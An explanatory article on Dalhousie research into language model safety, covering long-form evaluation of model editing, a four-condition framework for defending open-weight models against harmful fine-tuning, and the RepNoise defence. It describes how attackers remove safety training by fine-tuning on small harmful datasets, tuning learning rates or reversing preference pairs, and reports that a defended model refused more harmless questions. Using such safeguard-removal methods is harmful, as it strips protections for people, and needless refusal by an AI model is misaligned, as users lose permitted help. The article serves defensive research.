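# Frank Rudzicz, Hassan Sajjad and Domenic Rosati at Dalhousie: research on language model safety

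## Who are the researchers, and what did their model-editing study find?

Frank Rudzicz, Hassan Sajjad and Domenic Rosati are computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada. Among other things, they work on the safety of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their best-known joint papers address the problem that once a company releases a model for download, users can retrain it to help with things its makers trained it to refuse. The three have tried to define what a defence against such retraining must do, have built one, and in 2026 proved a limit on a broad class of these defences. In February 2024 they also published a study of a related problem, how to change a single fact inside a model and what else changes along with it.

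### The people and their funding

Rudzicz is a professor and Killam Memorial Chair at Dalhousie and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. He works mainly on speech, language and machine learning in health, and also on responsible AI. He joined Dalhousie from the University of Toronto in 2023. He and his students had already developed a test that estimates the likelihood of dementia from a 40-second voice recording, and they founded a company, Winterlight Labs, based on it.

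Sajjad, an associate professor, directs the HyperMatrix research group, whose topics include interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), the safety of open-weight models and model editing. Both professors supervise Rosati, a PhD student who lists the safety of machine learning systems as a primary interest. Rosati began the doctorate in 2023, according to Dalhousie University's *People* page. Rosati is the first author of the editing study and of all three main papers on harmful retraining.

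Those three papers also have authors from outside Dalhousie. Jan Wehner was at TU Delft in the Netherlands for *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), and at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany when Rosati, Wehner and colleagues published *Representation Noising* (2024). Kai Williams was at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, and Lukasz Bartoszcze and Carsten Maple were at the University of Warwick in England. Subhabrata Majumdar was at the AI company Vijil while working on representation noising, and at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore by the time Rosati, Zeng and colleagues published *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026).

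A Killam Predoctoral Fellowship supports Rosati. The Vector Institute and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada supplied computing for the editing study. The 2026 paper also received support from NSERC, Canada's federal funder of science, and computing through a grant from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Dalhousie's *Research* page lists two larger awards to Rudzicz, both from 2026. Amazon gave US$257,710 for "Representation Immunization on Trainium" (Trainium is its chip for training AI), and NSERC gave $345,000 for a framework on the safety, interpretability and ethical deployment of language models.

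In public, Rudzicz mostly describes AI as a useful technology that Atlantic Canada should get good at. Dalhousie University's profile *Dalhousie's new Killam Memorial Chair plans to put AI to work* (2025) reports that he accepts the need for caution but focuses on the good AI can do, especially in health care. At a town hall in February 2026, he urged people to step back from the news and learn what AI is really about. He also called local talent and investment "the way we survive this phase", according to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie experts push for AI optimism at Halifax town hall* (2026).

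In August 2026 Dalhousie launched the Atlantic AI Institute, which Rudzicz directs. At the launch he asked whether the region would "merely adopt systems and decisions developed elsewhere" or help design, evaluate and govern them, according to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie launches Atlantic AI Institute to help shape responsible AI* (2026). The institute began with about 50 core members from 10 faculties and units. It builds on a big-data institute that Dalhousie started in 2013 under Stan Matwin.

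These are one professor's remarks about AI in his region. In the joint papers, all the coauthors make the much stronger claim that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if retraining can easily remove its safeguards.

### How training changes a model

A language model computes from a text how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, using a large set of stored numbers called weights. Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model that the Dalhousie researchers used in many of their early experiments, has about seven billion weights.

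Training sets the weights. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For a single token the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. That comes to about 0.7 if the right token had a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it had one in a hundred. The program then works out which way to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, and nudges them all at once. That is one training step. In its simplest form it reads

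$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the nudge. It is usually tiny: for one set of models in the editing study the researchers used 0.000006. If the rate is too low, training takes a great many steps. If it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss can climb.

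Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Developers use it for safety training, which makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so more fine-tuning can undo them. A company that keeps its weights private can control how customers fine-tune the model. If it releases the weights openly, anyone can download and change them, and the company cannot recall them.

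A language model passes a text through a stack of layers before making a prediction, and each layer turns the text into a new list of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations for a given text is its representation. A representation can carry information that never appears in the output, which is one reason a model that refuses a request may still have most of what it would need to answer it.

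### The Eiffel Tower moves to Rome

When a country gets a new leader, a language model trained earlier still has the old one. Model editing is an attempt to change that one fact without retraining the whole model. Before 2024, researchers nearly always judged an edit by the next few tokens after a prompt. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, they would check whether "Rome" now followed "The Eiffel Tower is in" (efficacy) and whether a reworded question got the same answer (generalization). They also checked whether unrelated facts stayed the same (locality) and whether facts that follow from the edit changed with it (portability).

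People use language models to write paragraphs, though. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examines how an edit affects text of that length. All the authors were at Dalhousie, and they presented the work in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The study covers factual editing. It does not include harmful fine-tuning or test whether a model can resist it.

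The researchers asked each edited model for two articles, in separate runs. One was about the subject of the edit (here, the Eiffel Tower), and the other was about a closely related entity (the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands). Each prompt listed properties to cover, such as city, country and architect, but left the model to fill in their values. To find the related entity, the researchers searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the item that shared the most properties with the subject and with the old answer. They built 3,867 pairs of prompts from Counterfact, a standard collection of edits to which a model would assign low probability, and 3,522 from zSRE, a collection of factual questions.

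They then defined five measures:

- **Edit consistency**: the article on the tower puts it in Rome, and the article on the park does not contradict that.
- **Factual consistency**: other facts, such as the year the tower was completed, remain as they were.
- **Internal consistency**: neither article contradicts itself or the other.
- **Topicality**: each article stays on its subject.
- **Naturalness**: the text reads like something a person would write.

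For the human part of the study, the researchers took 12 edits from Counterfact and obtained three versions of both articles for each edit, making 72 passages. Llama 2 7B Chat wrote one version without any edit, the same model wrote another after an edit with a method called ROME, and the researchers wrote the third as if the edit were true. Eight graduate students in computer science each rated nine pairs of articles on nine questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, for 648 ratings in all. The human-written articles scored highest. The ROME-edited model did better than the unedited model on edit consistency and topicality, and worse on nearly everything else.

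The sample is small, and the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was roughly 0.3. It reached only 0.348 after the researchers replaced some of the poorest surveys with ones from new volunteers. Agreement was decent on edit consistency (0.55), poor on factual consistency (0.21), and absent on internal consistency, meaning whether a passage contradicted itself (−0.02). The internal consistency ratings therefore deserve little weight.

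A second exercise gave firmer results. Four of the authors read 726 pairs of a passage and a claim, and marked whether the passage supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Their agreement was 0.63 to 0.65. As in the first exercise, ROME's passages kept fewer of the original facts than the unedited model's or the human ones.

### Five editing methods compared

Human ratings were too slow to collect for a larger comparison, so the researchers trained automatic raters. They had GPT-4 answer the survey questions for a new set of passages, then fine-tuned a smaller language model, DeBERTaV3, on the resulting 7,164 ratings, with a separate copy for each question. Agreement between these raters and the students was 0.45. For the main comparison, the researchers added all the human ratings to the training data and reported agreement of 0.62, but this left no human ratings for an independent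 check. They also trained a classifier on the supports-or-contradicts labels.

Constrained fine-tuning (FT) trains the model on the new fact while limiting how far the weights may move. MEND uses a second network, trained beforehand, to compute the change in the weights. ROME locates the weights that seem to store the fact and rewrites them, and MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers tried all five methods on four models, with 300 edits and 600 passages for each combination. The table gives mean ratings for Llama 2 7B Chat, where 7 is best. The first two columns refer to the article on the subject of the edit.

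| Method | Edit consistency | Factual consistency | Two articles agree | Topicality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| FT | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

ROME and MEMIT put the new fact into the text most reliably but did the most damage to the old ones. Rosati and colleagues call this damage factual drift, and their classifier also detected it. Plain fine-tuning came close to both methods on this model, though the paper's emphasis on ROME and MEMIT somewhat obscures this. Results differed on GPT-J, an older open model, where MEND had the best edit consistency (3.2) with no loss of other facts, and MEMIT barely made the edit (2.1). The spread around these averages is wide, often two points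 or more, so small gaps between methods mean little.

The main finding is that scores on the older tests, which use short completions, barely correlated with the quality of longer text. Edit consistency correlated with the short-form measures at only 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and factual and internal consistency at between −0.08 and 0.05. The researchers suspect that short tests mostly measure which words tend to occur together. Noise in the study's own ratings may explain part of the weak correlation, especially for internal consistency, but two separate measures support the factual-drift result.

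They also read 200 of the lowest-rated outputs. In one, MEMIT had successfully changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, but the article then described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. Another article had Nintendo as the creator of the iPod in one sentence and Apple in the next. An article on Milan, which an edit had placed in Japan, drifted into describing Tokyo.

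The researchers accept that some edits should change other facts. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then the park around it, the Champ de Mars, arguably is too. Under the survey's instructions, a passage that puts the park in Rome gets the highest score for reflecting the edit and the lowest for keeping the old facts. Still, they found no significant correlation between edit consistency and factual consistency, so drift does not seem to be simply a result of thorough editing. Some drift is also unrelated to the edit: when an edit moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney, the text changed its members and subgenre as well.

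### Later tests of model editing

The study did not test many edits made one after another. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, and also re-examined the short tests. They found two practices that inflated earlier scores. Testers fed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step (teacher forcing), so one mistake could not affect the rest, and they cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid whatever came next. With ordinary question answering, success on Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME reached 58.5%. GRACE, a newer method, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added false information. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate was around 10%.

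This strongly supports the Dalhousie complaint about short completions, and it comes from a different group with far more test cases. The practice has begun to change. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core test, for the reasons Yang and colleagues gave. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) instead asked edited models to fact-check statements that contained the new fact, and concluded that editing is too aggressive for the models to judge the statements by their meaning.

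"Long-form editing" now has a second meaning. *AnyEdit* (2025) and its successor *AnyEdit++* (2026) insert whole passages of new knowledge and score the output by its similarity to a target text. This measures whether the passage was inserted, but not whether a one-word edit disrupted everything around it. *ManiEdit* (2026) is closer to the Champ de Mars test, since one of its benchmarks includes questions whose answers depend on the edited fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) likewise describes the task as keeping a fact consistent throughout a long text, such as a biography.

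In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) at Dalhousie avoided changing the model's weights, citing the long-form study on how hard it is to determine the full damage. Their method stores each edit in a lookup table beside the model and applies it when a new prompt's representation is close enough to the stored one. But representations follow wording more than meaning, so "The twin city of Portsmouth is" often lay closer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" than a true paraphrase did. To correct this, they trained a small network to bring the representations of paraphrases closer together and separate those of prompts that are only similarly worded. Their main score averages edit success, generalization and locality, which are short-form measures that the earlier study had found inadequate.

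## What must a defence against harmful fine-tuning achieve?

In late 2023 several groups showed that a little fine-tuning could remove a language model's safeguards. Others had begun to propose defences, but researchers had not agreed on what a successful defence must do. In February 2024 Rosati, Sajjad, Rudzicz and four coauthors set out four conditions for a defence, with advice on how to test them, in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. A revised version of the paper appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference.

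### The vulnerability argument

The authors call their claim about easily removed safeguards the vulnerability argument: good behaviour in use does not make such a model safe.

There was already good evidence that safeguards were easy to remove. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Researchers fine-tuned it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's customization service, for less than $0.20, and it then answered most harmful requests. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Llama 2 Chat. Both models answered kinds of request that were not among the 10 examples, so the training had probably uncovered abilities they already had. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards to some extent.

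People were doing this outside laboratories too. When the immunization authors searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in February 2024, "uncensored" returned 267 results, "toxic" 43 and "evil" 21. Many of these models were for fiction, role-play or research, and the authors found none trained explicitly for fraud or other crimes. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a much broader search of the site, which found 12,360 repositories associated with the removal of safeguards. About two-thirds were compressed copies, and 3,471 were original uncensored models. The two searches used methods too different for their counts to give a growth rate.

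So a refusal built into released weights offers no lasting protection, and anyone deciding whether to release a model should ask what it could do after retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as necessary to any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

The argument does not establish how much harm a particular model adds. A model that knows nothing useful about weapons cannot help with them even after its refusals are removed. An attacker also gains little by stripping a model's safeguards if an equally capable model without them is already available. In a forum post that summarizes the paper, also called *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and coauthors concede that their work rests on the "(maybe too) strong assumption" that developers will soon stop releasing models above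 a certain capability without safeguards.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The direct way to assess a given model is to fine-tune it for harm before release and measure the result, but few developers report doing so. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model with a published test of this kind, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

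The vulnerability argument also depends heavily on what "easily" means. Casper and colleagues, who include Rudzicz, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Without some standard of effort, the argument would therefore count against every open-weight model. The immunization paper provides that standard by measuring a defence against the resources available to an attacker.

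### The attacker and the defender

In the forum post's imagined case, Meta releases a very capable model with careful safety training. A criminal fine-tunes it on a small set of phishing emails and text messages. The model then helps write more of them, build fraudulent websites and collect credit card numbers.

In general terms, the attacker gathers a dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ of prompts $X$, each paired with the harmful answer $Y$ that the model should learn to give. Training then looks for the weights that make the average loss on those answers as low as possible:

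$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(X_i),\, Y_i\big)$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset. The attack is ordinary fine-tuning on a harmful dataset. The authors assume that the attacker has enough data and can pay for a limited number of steps, but cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could do that would not need another developer's weights, and the authors rely on controls on computing power to deal with such attackers.

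Once attackers have a model's weights, through an open release or theft, they can change its architecture, its training objective or anything else, so the defence must already be in place. Security researchers call this the white-box setting. A company that only sells fine-tuning as a service is in a stronger position, because it can filter customers' data and monitor the resulting models' output. Rosati and his colleagues concentrate on the white-box case, partly because a defence that works there would also work for a fine-tuning service.

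Harmful fine-tuning differs in timing and method from two better-known attacks, backdoors and jailbreaks. To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with a model before its release so that a secret trigger causes bad behaviour, and then has to keep the trigger hidden. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals while the model is in use, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights after release, and the attacker has nothing to hide because they control both the training and the use. Progress on one of these problems does not solve the others. A model that resists harmful fine-tuning but can be jailbroken is still unsafe, as the forum post acknowledges.

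### The four conditions

The conditions use two measures, $f$ for how harmful a model's outputs are and $g$ for how well the model does ordinary tasks. The defender chooses a threshold $\phi$, the highest acceptable value of $f$. After $t$ steps of fine-tuning, the undefended model is $M_t$ and the defended, or "immunized", model is $M^*_t$. This notation is slightly simpler than the paper's.

**Resistance** comes in two strengths. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful fine-tuning takes it past the threshold:

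$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

It has weak resistance if this holds for as long as the attacker can afford to continue, that is, for a budget of $T$ steps:

$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

The inequality in the paper's formula for weak resistance points one way in the first version and the other way in the published one, but the wording is clear in both: producing a harmful model must take more resources than the attacker has. The published version also has a stricter definition of strong resistance. The first version defined it as a limit as $t$ goes to infinity, so a model that turned harmful for a while and later recovered would have qualified, even though an attacker could simply stop training at the harmful point.

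**Stability** means that the defended model, before anyone fine-tunes it, is about as good at harmless tasks as the original:

$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference set of such tasks. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the resistance condition by wrecking the model.

**Generalization** is necessary because the defender will not have the attacker's data. If the defender builds $M^*$ using one set of harmful examples, $D_{\text{harm}}$, it must also resist training on another set, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, that shares no examples with the first:

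$$f(M^*_t, D'_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi, \qquad D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \varnothing$$

In the easier, in-domain case, the defender's and attacker's data contain the same kind of harm, such as toxic comments. In the cross-domain case, the defender might have prepared with toxic comments while the attacker trains on answers to dangerous questions. The paper leaves open how much of this is realistic to expect.

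**Trainability** means that honest users can still fine-tune the model. On a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, it should reach about the same performance as the undefended model in about the same number of steps:

$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. This last condition is optional, since a model that nobody can retrain for any purpose is still safe from harmful retraining. The authors want it anyway. Much of the value of an open-weight model lies in adapting it, and if a defence prevented that, people with perfectly good intentions would try to break the defence or would press developers for undefended models. Either would help attackers as well. The first version also raises the possibility that only models that cannot learn anything new can have strong resistance, for instance because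 their weights are encrypted.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the harm score runs from 0 to 1 and the defender sets the threshold at 0.3. Under harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model passes 0.3 after 100 steps and the defended one after 5,000. If the attacker has a budget for only 1,000 steps, the defended model is still below 0.3 when the attack ends. The defence therefore provides weak resistance, but not strong resistance, because the model would pass the threshold with enough steps. Although the defence makes the attack take 50 times as many steps, an attacker with a budget for 10,000 would still succeed.

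Whether 5,000 steps is a lot depends on how much time and money they take. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The immunization paper says only that defenders should plan for an attacker whose budget is too small to train a model from scratch, which leaves an enormous range. A defence could meet the definition of weak resistance for some budget $T$ and still be trivial for a real criminal to overcome. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much the need to collect harmful training data would hold attackers back. The immunization paper assumes that attackers have enough of it.

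The figure of 5,000 also depends on the attacker's training settings, not just on the model. If the attacker doubled the learning rate and passed 0.3 after 800 steps, weak resistance would fail under the same budget.

### Testing a defence

For that reason, the authors want researchers to try a wide range of learning rates, from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. They also recommend large datasets and repeated passes through them. The forum post suggests at least 10,000 harmful examples. A mathematical guarantee would be best, such as a lower bound on the number of examples an attacker needs.

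The harmfulness threshold a defence must meet matters as much as the attack it faces. A strict threshold is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A looser one requires only that the defended model be less harmful after the attack than an undefended model would be. The authors accept the looser test as a research goal for difficult datasets, but they do not count passing it as a defence.

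To test generalization, researchers can hold back a whole category of harm. BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with harmful and harmless answers, is sorted by topic, so a defender could leave out animal abuse, for example, and then use it for the attack. To measure stability, the authors prefer standard tests of knowledge and ability to a model's loss on general text. They would also check that the defence has not made the model more biased or easier to jailbreak. To test trainability, researchers need tasks that the model does badly at first, since otherwise they would have no improvement to observe.

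They also ask researchers to attack their own defences as someone who knew how the defences worked would. If a defence relies on the attacker following the gradient, for example, the tests should include Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Later experience supports this advice. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other groups attack them, according to Casper and colleagues. An attacker can choose data and settings that the defender never simulated, a weakness that *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines.

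### Limits of the framework

The conditions cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They leave out model editing. They also leave out preference methods such as DPO, which train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An attacker can reverse preference training by swapping the answers in each pair. The gap is substantial, because a defence could meet all four conditions as written and still be untested against methods already in common use. The paper's own search of Hugging Face found several models that people had uncensored or made toxic with DPO, and one that someone had made by merging two existing models.

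The framework also leaves the definition of harm to the defender. The authors acknowledge that such definitions are contentious and may protect some groups at the expense of others. Building and testing a defence requires collections of harmful examples, which an attacker could also train on. The authors suggest keeping these collections private, using material that is already public, or working with harmless substitutes.

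### A first trial

An appendix to the paper applies the tests to a simple defence, mainly to show how the measurements work. The researchers took 380 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, 300 for training and 80 for testing. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to make refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely, then attacked it with one pass (75 steps) of harmful fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The threshold was the original model's average of 1.22, and the defended model also scored 1.22 after the attack.

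This looks like success only because the model's outputs had become incoherent. By step 50, it was answering a question about blocking a toilet with strings of disconnected words. It had kept its performance on general text before the attack, but it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data. Harmful training succeeded at a learning rate of 0.0001, only slightly above the 0.00008 used in the main run. The authors concluded that the experiment demonstrated neither strong nor weak resistance, and that this defence was too poor even to serve as a baseline. A few months later, they published representation noising, their first serious attempt to meet the conditions.

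## How does representation noising work, and what did its tests show?

After the simple defence in their first trial failed, Rosati and colleagues tried a more targeted one, RepNoise, in *Representation Noising*. They scrambled the activations a model would need to write harmful text and tried to leave everything else unchanged. They presented the method at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference.

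Representation noising is based on the premise that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Earlier studies had suggested this. Researchers who disabled parts of models found that safe behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, and others found that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper around abilities the model keeps. This would explain why so few examples can undo safety training, since the attacker has to teach the model almost nothing. If the developer damaged the harmful ability itself before release, the attacker would have to rebuild it.

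### The three-part loss

RepNoise is itself a kind of fine-tuning, which the developer carries out before releasing the weights. It minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha \cdot \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta \cdot \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The training data pair each harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal or other safe reply. The stability term is the ordinary loss on the safe replies, and keeping it low preserves the model's fluency and its refusals. The ascent term is the ordinary loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises this loss and makes harmful answers less probable. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces that distance. α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

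Raising the loss on harmful text is not enough alone, because training can make a harmful answer improbable by changing only the model's last layers, which turn representations into words. The earlier layers still contain the information needed for the answer, so an attacker only has to repair the last layers. The researchers tested a version called adversarial loss, which omits the noise term, and it gave almost no protection against their larger attacks.

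To compute the noise term, the program runs harmful text through the model and records the activations at every layer. It takes them just before the layer adds its result to the running total from earlier layers, since after that addition neighbouring layers look much alike. It then draws random vectors from a normal distribution and compares the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its standard form this is

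$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(n,n') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,n)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are activations, $n$ and $n'$ are noise vectors, and $k$ is a similarity score close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If activations resemble each other more than they resemble noise, the value is high. It is zero when the two distributions match. The program averages the result over all layers.

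The ascent term also covers every layer. The program applies the model's final output step to each layer's activations, as if that layer were the last, and computes the loss there. The researchers take the logarithm of the average so that this term does not dominate the others. They also mask the tokens that the two halves of a pair share, mainly the question, because the model must still understand a harmful question to refuse it.

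All of these parts seem necessary. Under the strongest attack in the main tests, the full method kept the harmfulness score (roughly, the probability that an answer is harmful) to 0.12. The score rose to 0.71 without the noise term, 0.74 without the ascent term, 0.74 without the mask, and 0.65 without the layer-by-layer ascent.

The main model used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so either the noise term or the ascent term had a thousand times the weight of the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which. In the formula above, α is the weight of the noise term. In the paper's pseudocode it is the weight of the ascent term, and the appendices use both versions.

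### The argument from mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Information theory shows that a model's output $Y$ cannot carry more information about the input $X$ than the representation $Z$ does, or $I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$. If the representation of a harmful text were pure noise, it would reveal nothing about the text, and later layers could not use it to predict the harmful answer.

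To connect this with the attacker's effort, the authors borrow a 2019 theory by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, which gives the probability that training will travel from one set of weights to another. Their simplified version is

$$p \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int e^{-\int \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\, d\theta$$

where $\theta_0$ are the released weights and $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker wants. The first factor depends on the difference in loss between the two, and the second on the gradients along the way, with large gradients counting as a difficult path. The authors argue that stripping information from representations raises the starting loss and the gradients, and so makes a successful attack less likely.

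This is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee. The authors dropped the random terms of the original theory and set another term, the divergence of the gradients, to zero. They call the second assumption strong and accept that the missing term may matter a great deal. Raising $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ also makes the first factor in the printed formula larger, while the proof needs it to shrink. And a higher loss does not always bring larger gradients, since the loss surface can be flat where the loss is high. In their conference slides, Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise is not an optimal solution even to the problem as they pose it, and that it needs empirical validation.

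### A place in representation engineering

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines representation engineering as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to some concept. This usually takes two steps. For example, a researcher might first compare a model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to lie, and take the difference as a direction for honesty. The researcher then adds that direction to the model's activations, which makes its answers more truthful.

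RepNoise is a borderline case under the two-step definition in Wehner and colleagues' survey, because it skips the first step: it never searches for a direction that represents harmfulness. They therefore class it under "Training Representations without a Concept Operator", with two other 2024 methods that they describe as pushing activations on harmful or unwanted material towards noise.

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, also divide the field into reading representations and controlling them. They describe RepNoise briefly among applications to open-source models but leave it out of their main table of methods. They liken it to Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning, which filters harmful examples out of training data. The resemblance is loose, because an attacker who has the weights would not run the filter. Wehner and Bartoszcze both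 coauthored the RepNoise paper, so the difference is not explained by unfamiliarity with the method.

### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. The researchers applied RepNoise with 10,000 pairs based on BeaverTails, which took just under two hours on four graphics processors that would have cost about CA$2.80 to rent. They then attacked the model with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and the larger attack took 26 minutes.

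A small classifier, trained on about 330,000 human-labelled BeaverTails answers, scored the model's replies to 300 new questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated at 0.77 with those of a GPT-4-family model acting as judge.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
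| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

RepNoise was the only defence that held in all six attacks. More safety training did not help. Of the other defences, gradient ascent only raises the loss on harmful text, while Vaccine tries to keep the model's embeddings close to their original values during later training. Security Vectors attaches an extra module during fine-tuning, so that the model behaves as if it had already learned the harmful task and has little left to learn. Security Vectors beat RepNoise at the lowest learning rate, but it works only where the defender controls the fine-tuning.

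These are best-case figures, because the researchers defended the model with the same examples they later used to attack it. The score is also a crude measure of danger. As a control, they trained a model with random weights on the 10,000 harmful examples, and it scored 0.82 to 0.86, higher than Llama. Such a model contains no information that would help a criminal, so text can score high merely by sounding harmful.

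A low score can also be misleading, because a model that writes incoherently stops the attacker without refusing the request. In extra tests at learning rates of 0.00004 and 0.00007, the defended model scored 0.00 because its output was no longer fluent. When the researchers applied RepNoise to the larger Llama 2 13B Chat and to four models from Alibaba's Qwen series, scores stayed at or below 0.12 under attack, but the output was often no longer fluent there either. Asked about taking corn from the roadside, one Qwen model replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn".

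In a second task, the researchers trained the model to continue offensive text, making four passes over 351 examples. Without a defence, toxicity rose from 0.24 to between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. With RepNoise, it fell from 0.17 to at most 0.07. Toxicity reached 0.36 with Security Vectors, and gradient ascent failed at the highest learning rate, where toxicity was 0.76.

### Effects on ordinary use

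RepNoise barely changed the model's results on general benchmarks. Its score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Measures of social bias did not change significantly.

Representation noising made the model more reluctant to answer harmless questions that look dangerous, such as one asking for the definition of a bomb. The share it answered fully fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because partial refusals rose from 4% to 17%. The authors describe the increase in refusals as small, but users would probably notice it.

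Honest users could still fine-tune the defended model. The researchers trained it on five tasks that involve turning sentences into structured data, such as extracting a restaurant's name and price range from a description. It scored within 0.01 of the undefended model on all five. They then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples. The harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.08 after four of the tasks but reached 0.27 after the fifth, so harmless training may weaken the defence.

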